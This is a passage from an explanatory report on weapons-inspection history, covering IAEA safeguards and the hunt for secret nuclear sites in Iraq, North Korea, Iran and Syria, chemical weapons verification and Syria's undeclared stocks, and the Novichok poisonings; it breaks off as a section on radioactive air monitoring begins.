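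When the next session opened on 17 August, governments had submitted only one working paper for it, from Iran, on attacks on peaceful biological facilities. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that the United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the verification text. By the end of the week, delegates had settled almost all the points on what the new group would discuss. The secretariat calculated that they had agreed on 93.5 per cent of the whole draft, at least informally. That percentage is a poor guide to how close they are to a deal, because any state can still reject the whole package and the remaining passages include some of the oldest disputes. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) singles out export controls as deeply contested.

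The group's last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding". If the delegates agree, governments can start discussing verification measures in 2027. The review conference after that is due in 2032.

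## Iraq and the search for undeclared nuclear sites, 1991–2009

Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty required countries that joined without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, the IAEA's system of accounting and inspection. Iraq belonged to the treaty from 1969 and let inspectors in, but they missed the secret effort it made for most of the 1980s to enrich uranium for a bomb.

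### Checking the books

Under the safeguards in place before 1991, a government declared how much uranium and plutonium it had, and inspectors counted, weighed and measured the material to check the figures. Between visits, seals on containers and cameras in storerooms showed whether anyone had moved the material. At a processing plant, inspectors took the opening stock, added what had arrived, subtracted what had left and compared the result with the closing stock.

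The two figures never match exactly, because every measurement has an error. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. If a large plant handles 8,000 kilograms a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, the error could be 80 kilograms. Iraq was a much easier case because inspectors could count the fuel elements in its research reactors one by one, and the count matched what Iraq had declared.

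But inspectors normally went only to agreed points in declared facilities. The IAEA could in principle demand a "special inspection" elsewhere, though it had never used that power to look for an undeclared site. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) reports that inspectors visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, twice a year to see two reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store, which together took up little more than a quarter of the site. Iraq was doing secret enrichment research in other buildings there.

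Iraq also planned to exploit the timing of inspections. According to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, inspectors checked Iraq's highly enriched reactor fuel in November 1990, three months after the invasion of Kuwait. Iraq intended to seize the fuel afterwards and have the metal for a weapon ready by April 1991. The next inspection would normally have come around May, so safeguards might well have detected the theft, but too late. Allied bombing in January 1991 ended the plan, and the IAEA learned of it only in August 1995.

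### A trail of magnets

After the Gulf War, UN Security Council Resolution 687 required Iraq to declare its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and its long-range missiles, and to let inspectors examine them. The IAEA handled the nuclear inspections, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest. On 27 April 1991 Iraq declared 23 buildings at Tuwaitha and a uranium plant at Al Qaim. The Federation of American Scientists lists what Iraq left out, including enrichment sites at Tarmiya and Sharqat and a weapons development centre at Al Atheer.

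The first inspectors reached Tuwaitha in May. Bombs had hit every important building, and the Iraqis had removed the equipment, burned records and scattered debris from elsewhere to cover traces of earlier work. At Tarmiya, which Iraq said had made transformers, the inspectors noticed rows of identical electrical cabinets and a power supply far too large for a transformer factory.

Reconnaissance photographs then showed Iraqis digging up large buried discs near Tuwaitha as soon as the team had left. Veterans of the American wartime bomb project studied the inspectors' pictures of Tarmiya and helped identify the purpose of the site. Iraq had been building calutrons, and the discs were their magnets. A calutron gives uranium atoms an electric charge and sends them through a magnetic field. Atoms of uranium-235, the isotope needed for a bomb, are slightly lighter than the common uranium-238,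 so they curve more tightly and land in a separate collector.

In late June a second team tried to inspect the military camp where the magnets had gone. Guards kept it out for three days, and by then the equipment had disappeared. The team later arrived unannounced at another camp. While guards argued at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Colleagues chased it by car and photographed nearly a hundred lorries, many carrying uncovered magnets and other parts. The inspectors had relied on intelligence to know where to go, but they had taken the photographs themselves, so the UN could use them openly as evidence.

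On 7 July Iraq admitted to three enrichment methods and nearly 400 tonnes of unreported uranium. In September inspectors seized papers on bomb design from an office in Baghdad, and Iraqi forces held the inspectors in its car park for four days. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium* concludes that Iraq expected to have large amounts of weapons material by the mid-1990s. The Washington Institute's *Nuclear Arms Inspections in Iraq* (2002) says that before the war Iraq was only a year away from a workable weapon. The two estimates may describe different routes, since the plan to seize reactor fuel might have produced one bomb long before the enrichment plants were ready.

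Iraq's use of calutrons to enrich uranium had helped it hide its program. The United States had stopped using them to produce bomb uranium soon after the Second World War, and the inspectors' first leads pointed to centrifuges. Thorne objects to calling calutrons obsolete, because a government that does not care about cost can still use them. Tips could also be wrong. In 1992 a team looked for an underground plutonium reactor in Salah al-Din province and, according to a United Nations report, found no underground facility.

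### Particles on a cotton cloth

Because the buildings had been bombed, inspectors in Iraq had to look for smaller traces of nuclear material. The IAEA says they had no way to collect ordinary samples, so they wiped damaged equipment with cotton towels. This method became environmental sampling, which works because every nuclear process, however well sealed, releases a little material.

An inspector wipes a wall, pipe or machine with a clean cotton square 10 centimetres across and seals it in a bag. The IAEA's *Detecting nuclear material smaller than a pin* describes how laboratory technicians vacuum microscopic particles off the cloth and onto a small disc. A beam of charged atoms then knocks material off the particles, and a magnet sorts the fragments by mass so the instrument can count each isotope.

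The isotope ratio shows how the uranium was processed. Natural uranium contains 0.7 per cent uranium-235, most reactor fuel 3 to 5 per cent and weapons uranium about 90 per cent. A country that says it has never enriched uranium should therefore have only natural particles on its equipment, or depleted ones if it has imported depleted uranium. Uranium-236 indicates that some of the material has been inside a reactor.

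Laboratories also dissolve whole swipes and measure the average enrichment, which can hide a single suspicious particle. Suppose a cloth holds 999 particles of natural uranium and one of the same size enriched to 90 per cent. The average is about 0.8 per cent, which is easy to overlook, but analysing the particles one by one can find the weapons-grade particle. By one IAEA count, the agency has collected about 15,000 samples from more than 450 locations in 84 countries.

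Environmental sampling has two serious limits. Inspectors have to reach the right place, and a particle does not show how much material was there or how the particle arrived. Second-hand equipment can carry particles from another country, which later complicated the investigation in Iran.

### North Korea's plutonium

The technique had its first major test in North Korea. In May 1992 the country declared that it had once, in 1990, separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel rods. Inspectors took swipes and other samples at its Yongbyon nuclear complex to check this claim.

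Reactor plutonium contains some plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows when the separation took place. After one year there are about 5 americium atoms for every 100 remaining plutonium-241 atoms, after two years about 10, and after three years about 16. The ages of the plutonium in the samples indicated separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

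The IAEA also compared the plutonium with the waste that North Korea said had come from the same fuel. The isotopes in the plutonium and the waste should have matched, but they did not.

The samples showed that the declaration was false, but not how much plutonium was missing. American intelligence thought there might be enough for one or two bombs, though the true amount could have been much smaller. Satellite pictures showed two places where North Korea seemed to be hiding waste that might have shown how much there was. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

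### The Additional Protocol

After the cases of Iraq and North Korea, governments accepted that safeguards had to cover more than declared material. The IAEA began to take environmental samples in places its inspectors could already visit, and required countries to report a new nuclear plant when they decided to build it. Wider access needed new legal authority, so in May 1997 the agency's board approved a model Additional Protocol, which each country can accept or decline.

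| | Older safeguards | With the Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| What a country declares | Nuclear material and the facilities that hold it | Also uranium mines, every building on a nuclear site, related research, and factories and exports of equipment such as centrifuge parts |
| Where inspectors can go | Agreed points in declared facilities | Anywhere on a nuclear site, and other places to resolve a question |
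| Usual notice | 24 hours to a week | 24 hours, or two hours if they are already at the site |
| Environmental samples | Where inspectors already have access | Any place they visit under the protocol |

The longer declarations matter as much as the access. Under the older rules, a state did not have to declare a factory making centrifuge parts, because the factory held no uranium. Under the protocol, a state with a secret programme has to keep such factories, its researchers and its purchases consistent with a much longer false account. Access is still limited, because the host can use managed access to protect commercial secrets and the board must separately approve sampling across a wide region.

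Baker finds no known major failure of safeguards in countries with the protocol. That is encouraging, but these countries chose to accept it, and most probably had nothing to hide. Iran signed the protocol in 2003 and applied it for about two years without ratifying it. North Korea and Syria never brought it into force. The protocol has therefore been little tested in the countries that worried governments most.

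### Iraq's other weapons

By 1998 UNSCOM had overseen the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions and about 690 tonnes of chemical agents in Iraq. The IAEA reported, in conclusions reproduced by the Acronym Institute, that it had removed all weapons-usable nuclear material from Iraq and destroyed the country's means of producing more.

The biological programme was much harder to prove. Inspectors visited its main production plant, Al Hakam, in 1991, and the Iraqis told them it made animal feed. The best evidence came from purchasing records. UNSCOM found that in 1988 alone Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the food on which laboratories grow bacteria. Iraqi hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so this was almost 200 years' supply of a product that keeps for only a few years.

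On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents for military use but denied putting them into weapons. In August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with anthrax, botulinum toxin and aflatoxin. It also led inspectors to a chicken farm containing more than half a million pages of weapons documents, which it said Kamel had hidden. The defection prompted the second admission, but the first came earlier, after months of pressure from inspectors over the growth medium.

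Iraq secretly destroyed many weapons in the summer of 1991, which created a lasting problem for inspectors. They could dig up fragments and question witnesses, but they could not confirm that every item had been destroyed. A table from the Parliament of Australia lists 50 missile warheads that UNSCOM still could not account for. "Unaccounted for" meant only that the records and remains did not add up, but governments that distrusted Iraq often took it to mean that the weapons still existed.

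UNSCOM left in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes. Its reputation suffered further when the press revealed that American intelligence had used its work to spy on the Iraqi government. A successor, UNMOVIC, took over in 1999 but could not enter Iraq for another three years.

### Wrong in the other direction

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies told Congress that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Inspectors returned in November, and UNMOVIC carried out more than 700 inspections at about 400 sites before leaving in March 2003. It supervised the destruction of about 70 missiles that exceeded the permitted range and found some empty chemical warheads, but no stockpiles. The IAEA reported no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. It also established that documents describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium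 from Niger were forgeries.

The United States and Britain invaded anyway. An American-led search team, the Iraq Survey Group, later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons in 2003. Troops did find several thousand chemical shells, mostly corroded and made before 1991. An American commission reported in 2005 that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons.

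The intelligence agencies had reasons for suspicion. They had underestimated Iraq's programs before 1991, Iraq had lied to inspectors for years, and few good sources remained after 1998. One important claim, about mobile biological laboratories, came from a single defector who had made it up. The Iraq Survey Group also found that Saddam had wanted Iran to think he might still have banned weapons, which made his denials less convincing.

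Still, the inspections should have changed the estimate. Suppose an analyst is 90 per cent sure that weapons exist and thinks a thorough search would miss them 30 per cent of the time. If the search finds nothing, the analyst's confidence should fall to about 73 per cent, and to about 45 per cent if a second, independent search also finds nothing. But an analyst who assumes that Iraq's concealment always works will stay at 90 per cent however many searches find nothing. Some officials treated the lack of evidence as proof of how well Iraq hid its weapons.

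### Smaller enrichment plants

While inspectors were getting better at finding traces, enrichment plants became much easier to hide because centrifuges replaced gaseous diffusion. In gaseous diffusion, compressors push uranium gas through porous barriers that the lighter molecules pass slightly more easily. Each stage achieves so little that K-25, the wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, needed 2,892 stages. A centrifuge spins the gas so that the heavier molecules move towards the wall. In *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008) estimate that even early centrifuges needed only 30 to 40 stages to produce uranium for weapons.

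| | Gaseous diffusion | Centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity per separative work unit, the standard measure of enrichment | About 2,500 kWh | About 50 kWh in a modern plant |
| Power, and so heat, per square metre of plant | 10,000 watts | About 160 watts |
| Example of floor area | About 178,000 m² (K-25) | About 500 m² (small secret plant) |

The electricity figures come from the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*, an industry source, and the heat figures from Wood and colleagues. The table's figure for K-25's area is based on the Nuclear Museum's 44 acres, while OSTI, the US government's energy research archive, gives 60. The floor areas show how large a plant inspectors might have to find, but they are not a fair comparison of efficiency, because K-25 produced far more than a small secret plant would.

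*Estimation of the Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant* (Habib, 2007) describes the 500-square-metre plant. It would have 1,000 Pakistani-type centrifuges, draw about 200 kilowatts and produce 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year. It would use about 350 kilowatt-hours per separative work unit, which is seven times what modern centrifuges use but a seventh of what diffusion needs. The Federation of American Scientists' *Centrifuges and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation* puts centrifuges' power use at a tenth of diffusion's rather than a fiftieth, possibly because its figure is also based on older machines.

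A centrifuge plant uses about as much power per square metre as a restaurant, so an infrared camera cannot pick it out. Its pipes run below atmospheric pressure, so air tends to leak in instead of uranium leaking out. Wood and colleagues conclude that outside air samples are useless beyond a few kilometres, so they help only if someone already knows roughly where the plant is. Habib adds that sampling a whole region would be very expensive and that cheaper schemes would leave gaps.

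The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) reproduces a more than 50-year-old warning from an American contractor that a small secret centrifuge plant "would not be too difficult" to build. The danger attracted little attention for decades because only nuclear powers and their close allies had the technology. Then Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took European designs home and later sold parts and drawings to Iran and Libya.

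Kemp argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that nearly every country could now build basic centrifuges without foreign help, and that governments should pay more attention to why countries want weapons. A passage from his article in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) puts the cost of a plant that could supply one bomb a year at as little as $20 million. But Iraq's centrifuge work floundered until German engineers helped, and Iran and Libya bought from Khan. Outsiders have fewer chances to discover a program that uses no foreign suppliers, because suppliers can talk and intelligence services can follow their shipments.

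Satellites might reveal little even about a known nuclear site. In November 2010, North Korea took the American scientist Siegfried Hecker into a hall at Yongbyon that he estimated held 2,000 centrifuges. American satellites had watched Yongbyon for decades, but no outside government had publicly identified the hall.

### Natanz, Al Kibar and Fordow

Dissidents and intelligence services, rather than routine inspections, exposed the three best-known secret nuclear sites of the 2000s, all before they began operating. These cases may make the searchers look more successful than they were, because nobody can count the sites they failed to find.

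In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear plant at Natanz. The following February, Iran confirmed that it was building two centrifuge plants there. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019) dates Iran's safeguards agreement to 1974. Iran had bought its first centrifuge drawings and parts in 1987, so the programme had stayed out of public view for about 15 years.

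Building Natanz in secret was probably not a violation in itself, because Iran had not yet accepted the stricter rule on reporting new plants. Under the old rule, it did not have to report a plant until 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. Secretly enriching uranium was a violation, and environmental samples helped to prove it. Iran renovated a workshop in Tehran before letting inspectors take samples there in August 2003, but the inspectors still found particles of enriched uranium. In October, Iran admitted to enrichment tests in 1999 and 2002. It blamed the highly enriched particles on imported parts, and the IAEA later found that Pakistani components largely supported this.

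Syria built a plutonium-producing reactor at Al Kibar, in its eastern desert, inside a plain square building without the usual visible cooling equipment. The United States later said that North Korea had helped. Israeli intelligence obtained photographs of the interior in 2007, and Israel bombed the site that September, which stopped the project but also destroyed much of the evidence. Syria quickly cleared the ruins and put up another building. The IAEA learned of the reactor from the United States only in April 2008. Its inspectors visited once, in June, and found particles of processed uranium. Syria said these came from Israeli bombs, which the IAEA thought unlikely. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was very likely a reactor.

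Fordow was a centrifuge plant inside a mountain near the Iranian city of Qom. Western intelligence services had watched it for years without telling the public. On 21 September 2009 Iran told the IAEA that it was building a new plant, apparently because it knew the intelligence services had found it. Four days later the American, British and French leaders announced the discovery.

Fordow's size was evidence that it was not built to fuel power reactors. It had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, and a large power reactor needs about 110,000 separative work units a year. Habib gives a range of 1 to 3 units a year for each centrifuge of the early Pakistani type that Iran had copied. At that rate, Fordow would have needed 12 to 37 years to enrich one year's fuel for such a reactor. The United States said that the plant could make material for one or two bombs a year. Iran Watch's *Fordow's Nuclear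 Potential* (2009) calculated that, at the rate Iran's machines were then achieving, making the material for one bomb would take two years.

Iran said the plant was a peaceful backup in case someone attacked its other sites. It also claimed to have reported Fordow in time, because it had gone back to the old 180-day rule in 2007. The IAEA replied that a country could not change the rule on its own. Inspectors first visited in October 2009, more than two years before the plant began enriching uranium, and kept returning until war interrupted inspections in June 2025.

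## Chemical weapons inspection, 1993–2026

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993, while UN inspectors were still uncovering what Iraq had hidden. It bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. It also gives inspectors a much clearer right to search sites a government has not declared than the IAEA had. The convention took effect in April 1997 and has 193 members. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, carries out the inspections.

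### Declared stocks

A state that joins the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare its chemical weapons and the plants that made them, and then destroy both. Eight states declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, of which Russia had about 40,000 and the United States almost 28,000.

Inspectors stayed at each destruction plant for as long as it ran. They counted the bombs, shells and containers going in and sampled the contents to check that they matched the declaration. They also used cameras and flow meters to follow the chemicals through the process. These checks left a government little chance of diverting weapons along the way.

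The convention set a deadline of 2007 for destroying declared stocks, with a possible extension to 2012. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, after delays over cost, safety and local opposition to burning the weapons. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session* (2025), inspectors have verified the destruction of all declared stocks. Throughout the delays, inspectors knew how much of these stocks remained, but they knew much less about weapons that a state had left out of its declaration.

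### Ordinary factories

The OPCW also checks that chemical companies are not making weapons. The rules for a plant depend on which of the convention's three schedules, if any, lists its chemicals.

| Group | What it covers | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Agents with almost no peaceful use, such as sarin and mustard gas | A state may keep up to one tonne in total, for example to test protective equipment |
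| Schedule 2 | Agents and ingredients with limited commercial use | Inspectors give 48 hours' notice and stay up to 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | Chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene | Five days' notice, up to 24 hours on site |
| Other plants | Factories making large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals | Five days' notice, up to 24 hours on site |

Inspectors tour the plant, compare its records with its declaration and sometimes take samples. In a normal recent year they make about 240 industry inspections, about 170 of them at plants in the last group. More than 4,000 such plants are open to inspection. If the OPCW chose among them at random, each would have about a 4 per cent chance of an inspection in any year and about a one in three chance over ten years. The number of inspections also depends on the OPCW's budget. *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms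 control* (Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau, 2002) reports that a budget shortfall in 2001 forced the OPCW to cut its inspections.

The schedules determine what companies must declare, but the ban covers any toxic chemical that someone intends to use to kill or harm people through its toxic effects. Chlorine is not on any schedule, because industry uses millions of tonnes of it, but a chlorine cylinder that an army drops on a town is a chemical weapon. Routine inspections can do little to prevent such attacks. There is a similar gap for riot control agents such as tear gas. The convention bans them as a method of warfare but lets police use them, and the OPCW has no right to inspect stocks of them regularly.

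### The inspection nobody has requested

Any member can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands and has no right to refuse. It must take the team to the edge of the site within 36 hours of the team's arrival in the country and let it inside within 108 hours. Meanwhile, the host must record vehicles leaving the site. The host can use managed access to protect its secrets, such as by limiting chemical tests to listed substances or letting inspectors pick a few rooms at random. If the host holds something back, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion in another way.

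The OPCW's Executive Council can stop a challenge inspection only if at least three-quarters of its 41 members (31) vote against it within 12 hours.

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, a Uppsala University blog post (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari), observes that these inspections go unused when the violator has a great power as its patron. That fits Syria, which Russia protected. Russia could not have blocked an inspection with its single vote on the OPCW Executive Council. But if Syria had kept the inspectors out, only the UN Security Council could have forced it to comply, and Russia has a veto there.

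Accusers have had other reasons to hesitate. They must name a site, which can expose an intelligence source, and the accused country has up to five days to move a small stock. If inspectors find nothing, that country can claim that the OPCW has cleared it. Governments that suspected Syria also had an easier option, because a special decision in 2013 let inspectors visit any site there that a member identified as suspicious.

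The OPCW cannot request a challenge inspection itself. In March 2026, after allegations of chemical attacks in Sudan's civil war, Director-General Fernando Arias told the Executive Council that his staff had "no authority to act on its own initiative". No member had sent him a sufficiently substantiated request (OPCW, *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council*, 2026).

### What a laboratory can prove

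Investigators of a suspected attack may have only soil, rubble, clothing or blood, in which a trace of the agent is mixed with thousands of other substances. Their main tool combines a gas chromatograph with a mass spectrometer. The chromatograph carries the vaporised sample through a long, thin tube whose coating holds back some compounds longer than others, so they come out at different times. The spectrometer then breaks each compound into charged fragments and measures their masses. Analysts compare the timing and the fragments with those of a known chemical.

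Suppose one unrelated compound in 100 leaves the tube at the same time as sarin and one in 1,000 breaks into similar fragments. If the two properties are independent, one in 100,000 will match sarin on both.

The OPCW uses laboratories in its member states and regularly tests them with samples whose contents they do not know. A laboratory fails if it reports a chemical that is not in the sample. The OPCW sends real samples to at least two laboratories, which analyze them separately. It used this method to confirm the tear gas CS in grenades and soil from the front line in Ukraine, in three reports between November 2024 and June 2025. Because Ukrainian investigators had collected the samples, the OPCW also had to check that nobody could have tampered with them in transit. The results identified the chemical but did not establish who had used it.

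Blood samples have given investigators more time to confirm exposure to a nerve agent. The agent disappears from the blood quickly, but some of it binds to proteins that last for weeks. In the 1990s Dutch chemists learned to release the agent from these proteins, and tested the method on stored blood from victims of the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway. One of the proteins has a half-life of about 12 days, so about 3 per cent of the altered protein is left after two months. At that rate, an instrument ten times as sensitive can detect exposure for about 40 days longer. The OPCW began certifying laboratories to test blood and urine samples in 2016.

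Impurities can also link a sample to its source. Different ways of making the same agent leave different by-products, so chemists can compare residue from a bomb crater with a known stockpile. They need a sample from that stockpile, which governments do not normally provide, although Syria did when it handed over its chemicals in 2014.

### Syria's false declaration

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin hit Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus. According to Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons*, American intelligence put the dead at more than 1,000. President Bashar al-Assad's government denied involvement and blamed rebels. The government joined the convention that September, under Russian and American pressure and to avoid air strikes.

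Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 27 production facilities. Inspectors had to check them during a civil war and could not safely reach one site near Aleppo, so Syrian staff filmed it with sealed cameras that recorded the place and time. Ships took the chemicals abroad in the first half of 2014, and an American vessel neutralised the most dangerous ones at sea. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) confirms that all the chemicals removed and all 27 facilities were destroyed.

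This deprived Assad's forces of a large arsenal in the middle of a war, but inspectors soon doubted that it was all Syria had. In April 2014 the OPCW set up a Declaration Assessment Team, which interviewed Syrian scientists, studied records and took samples. Some samples contained traces of agents that Syria had not declared at those sites, and some quantities were inconsistent. Syria repeatedly amended its declaration. The OPCW eventually listed 26 problems and had resolved only seven of them by May 2026.

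As in North Korea in 1992, inspectors could show that the declaration was wrong but not how much it left out, and the government they suspected controlled access to the places where undeclared material might be.

### Naming the attackers

The attacks continued, many with chlorine. On 4 April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the rebel-held town of Khan Shaykhun, almost three years after the last declared chemicals had left Syria.

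An OPCW Fact-Finding Mission could establish whether an attack had taken place but not who was responsible. In 2015 the Security Council created a joint UN and OPCW team to identify who was. It blamed the Syrian government for four attacks, including the one at Khan Shaykhun, and the Islamic State group for two.

Its laboratories found that the Khan Shaykhun sarin contained unusual impurities that also appeared in an ingredient from Syria's declared stockpile. This match alone would not rule out theft from a government store, so the investigators also relied on evidence that Syrian military aircraft had been near the town that morning. Russia and Syria objected that the investigators had never visited the town and that rebels could have tampered with the evidence or set off a bomb on the ground. The investigators replied that the crater was more consistent with a bomb dropped from an aircraft.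 Samples that the Syrian government itself had supplied from the town also contained sarin.

Russia vetoed the team's renewal in November 2017. In June 2018, OPCW members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Russia argued that the convention gave the OPCW no such power and that the decision encroached on the Security Council's authority. Supporters replied that the convention already required members to review compliance and respond to violations.

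The OPCW's new Investigation and Identification Team could not enter Syria until February 2025. It worked from interviews, samples, satellite images and other records, and its standard was "reasonable grounds", which is lower than the proof a criminal court needs. In five reports, the team attributed six attacks to Assad's forces and one to the Islamic State group. For the latest report, in January 2026, the new Syrian government gave the team access and original documents. The OPCW concluded that a Syrian military helicopter had dropped at least one gas cylinder on Kafr Zeita in 2016, injuring 35 people.

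The OPCW's most disputed finding concerns Douma, where 43 people died in April 2018. Two former OPCW inspectors challenged the organisation's conclusions, and one argued that two chlorine cylinders found there had probably been placed by hand. Russia and Syria cited leaked documents as proof that the OPCW had suppressed dissent. The OPCW replied that neither man had taken part in the later months of the investigation, when most of the work was done. Its identification team examined the possibility of staging, commissioned new modelling of the cylinders' impact and concluded in January 2023 that a Syrian helicopter had dropped the cylinders. Russia still rejects that conclusion.

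### After Assad

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited inspectors to look for what the old one had hidden. In 2025 the OPCW confirmed from interviews and documents that Assad's officials had deliberately left important parts of the programme out of Syria's declaration. The Associated Press' *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that the declaration listed 26 locations and that the OPCW suspects about 100 more.

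Those 100 locations are leads, and many may contain no weapons. By May 2026 inspectors had visited more than 20 places, some of them already declared, and thought Syria might have been required to declare at least four. Progress was slow because the sites could contain landmines or be in areas the government did not fully control, and Syria lacked the money and expertise to do the work alone. The OPCW also withdrew its staff for several weeks in the spring when security worsened.

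A cooperative government could still lose evidence. In August 2025 former weapons experts told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The OPCW advised the authorities to leave them in place, but both sides put off a visit because the area was unsafe. When inspectors arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Officials said the cylinders had left the base on 24 December and had reportedly ended up as scrap. At the scrapyard, inspectors found only parts that might have come from them.

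In May 2026 inspectors and Syrian teams finally found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, along with thousands of pages of documents. Arab 48's *سورية* (2026) reports that Syria's mission to the OPCW counted 54 aerial bombs like those used at Latamneh in 2017 and 25 ground-launched munitions like those used at Ghouta. The mission also announced the detention of 18 people, including senior officers. Syria's new rulers have an interest in incriminating Assad, but OPCW inspectors checked the finds themselves. Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief called them a "momentous discovery".

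The resemblance to weapons used at Ghouta and Latamneh supports the view that Assad's forces carried out those attacks. It doesn't settle the dispute over Douma, which involved chlorine cylinders.

In July the OPCW restored the voting rights it had taken from Syria in 2021 and, according to Newsday, approved plans to destroy some of the newly declared stock north of Damascus. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 bombs, the first declared Syrian chemical weapons to be destroyed since 2014. Syria's mission had reported 54 aerial bombs. Syria's state news agency reported that inspectors found more suspected equipment in early November (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*).

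The OPCW had good reason to doubt Syria's declaration within months, but it took more than 12 years to find these bombs and rockets, so the detection lag depends on which of the two counts as detection. Better chemistry helped to raise the doubts and to trace the sarin, but inspectors found the munitions only after the government that had hidden them fell.

### Poisons outside the lists

Novichoks are a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists began developing in secret in the 1970s. A Russian chemist revealed the programme in 1992, but the convention's negotiators did not put the agents on the schedules. The general ban still made it illegal to use them as weapons, but no state had to declare plants that could make them.

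In March 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter were poisoned with a nerve agent in Salisbury, England. That summer a discarded perfume bottle containing the same agent poisoned two people in nearby Amesbury, and one of them, Dawn Sturgess, died. OPCW staff took blood from the Skripals more than two weeks after they were poisoned, and the organisation's laboratories confirmed Britain's finding that the agent was a Novichok. The agent was very pure, which suggested a skilled maker but left few impurities to compare with samples from a possible source. The OPCW did not say where it had come from. Britain blamed Russia based on intelligence and police evidence, and later charged three men it identified as Russian military intelligence officers.

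Russia denied responsibility, said that other countries could make such agents and demanded a joint investigation. Its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, claimed that a Swiss laboratory had found a different substance, the incapacitating agent BZ. The OPCW replied that it had put a chemical related to BZ in a control sample to test the laboratories' work.

In November 2019 members, including Russia, agreed to add groups of Novichok agents to Schedule 1, the first change to the schedules since the convention began. The change took effect in June 2020. That August the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Siberia. OPCW staff took blood and urine samples from him in Berlin 17 days later, and the laboratories found an agent that was similar to the newly listed ones but not itself listed. Russian doctors said they had found no such poison. German, French and Swedish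 laboratories had each identified a Novichok before the OPCW reported its results.

Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024. Two years later Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that samples from his body contained epibatidine, a poison first found in a South American frog. *Россия направила в ОЗХО ноту*, an article on the Russian news site The Insider, reports that Russia's envoy to the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, called the accusation absurd. He also argued that the OPCW should not be discussing toxins and that they belonged under the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty with no inspectors. Arias replied that the chemical convention covers any toxic chemical used to kill, whether natural or synthetic. The OPCW pointed out that Schedule 1 already includes two natural poisons, ricin and saxitoxin.

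## Radioactive gas and particle monitoring, 1949–2026

The radioactive traces of a nuclear explosion can drift thousands of kilometres, so other countries can sometimes collect them without permission. Chemical weapons inspectors usually need a sample from the scene of an attack or from its victims. In 1944, American airmen tried to detect German plutonium production in a similar way to nuclear explosion monitoring, by looking for radioactive xenon in the air.

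Air sampling had its first major success five years later. On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union exploded its first nuclear device, in Kazakhstan, and US Air Force planes over the Pacific caught some of the dust on filters. According to the Congressional Research Service's *North Korea’s 2009 Nuclear Test*, a commercial laboratory dissolved the filters, separated several radioactive isotopes, including those of barium, cerium and molybdenum, and measured how fast each was decaying. From this the chemists worked out when each had formed. The isotopes had all formed at the same moment, so they must have come from a bomb rather than a reactor, which would have produced them over months.

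Bomb dust can also reveal an explosion's yield, its materials and some details of the design. Filters worked well as long as countries tested in the open air. China carried out the last such test in October 1980.

### What escapes from underground

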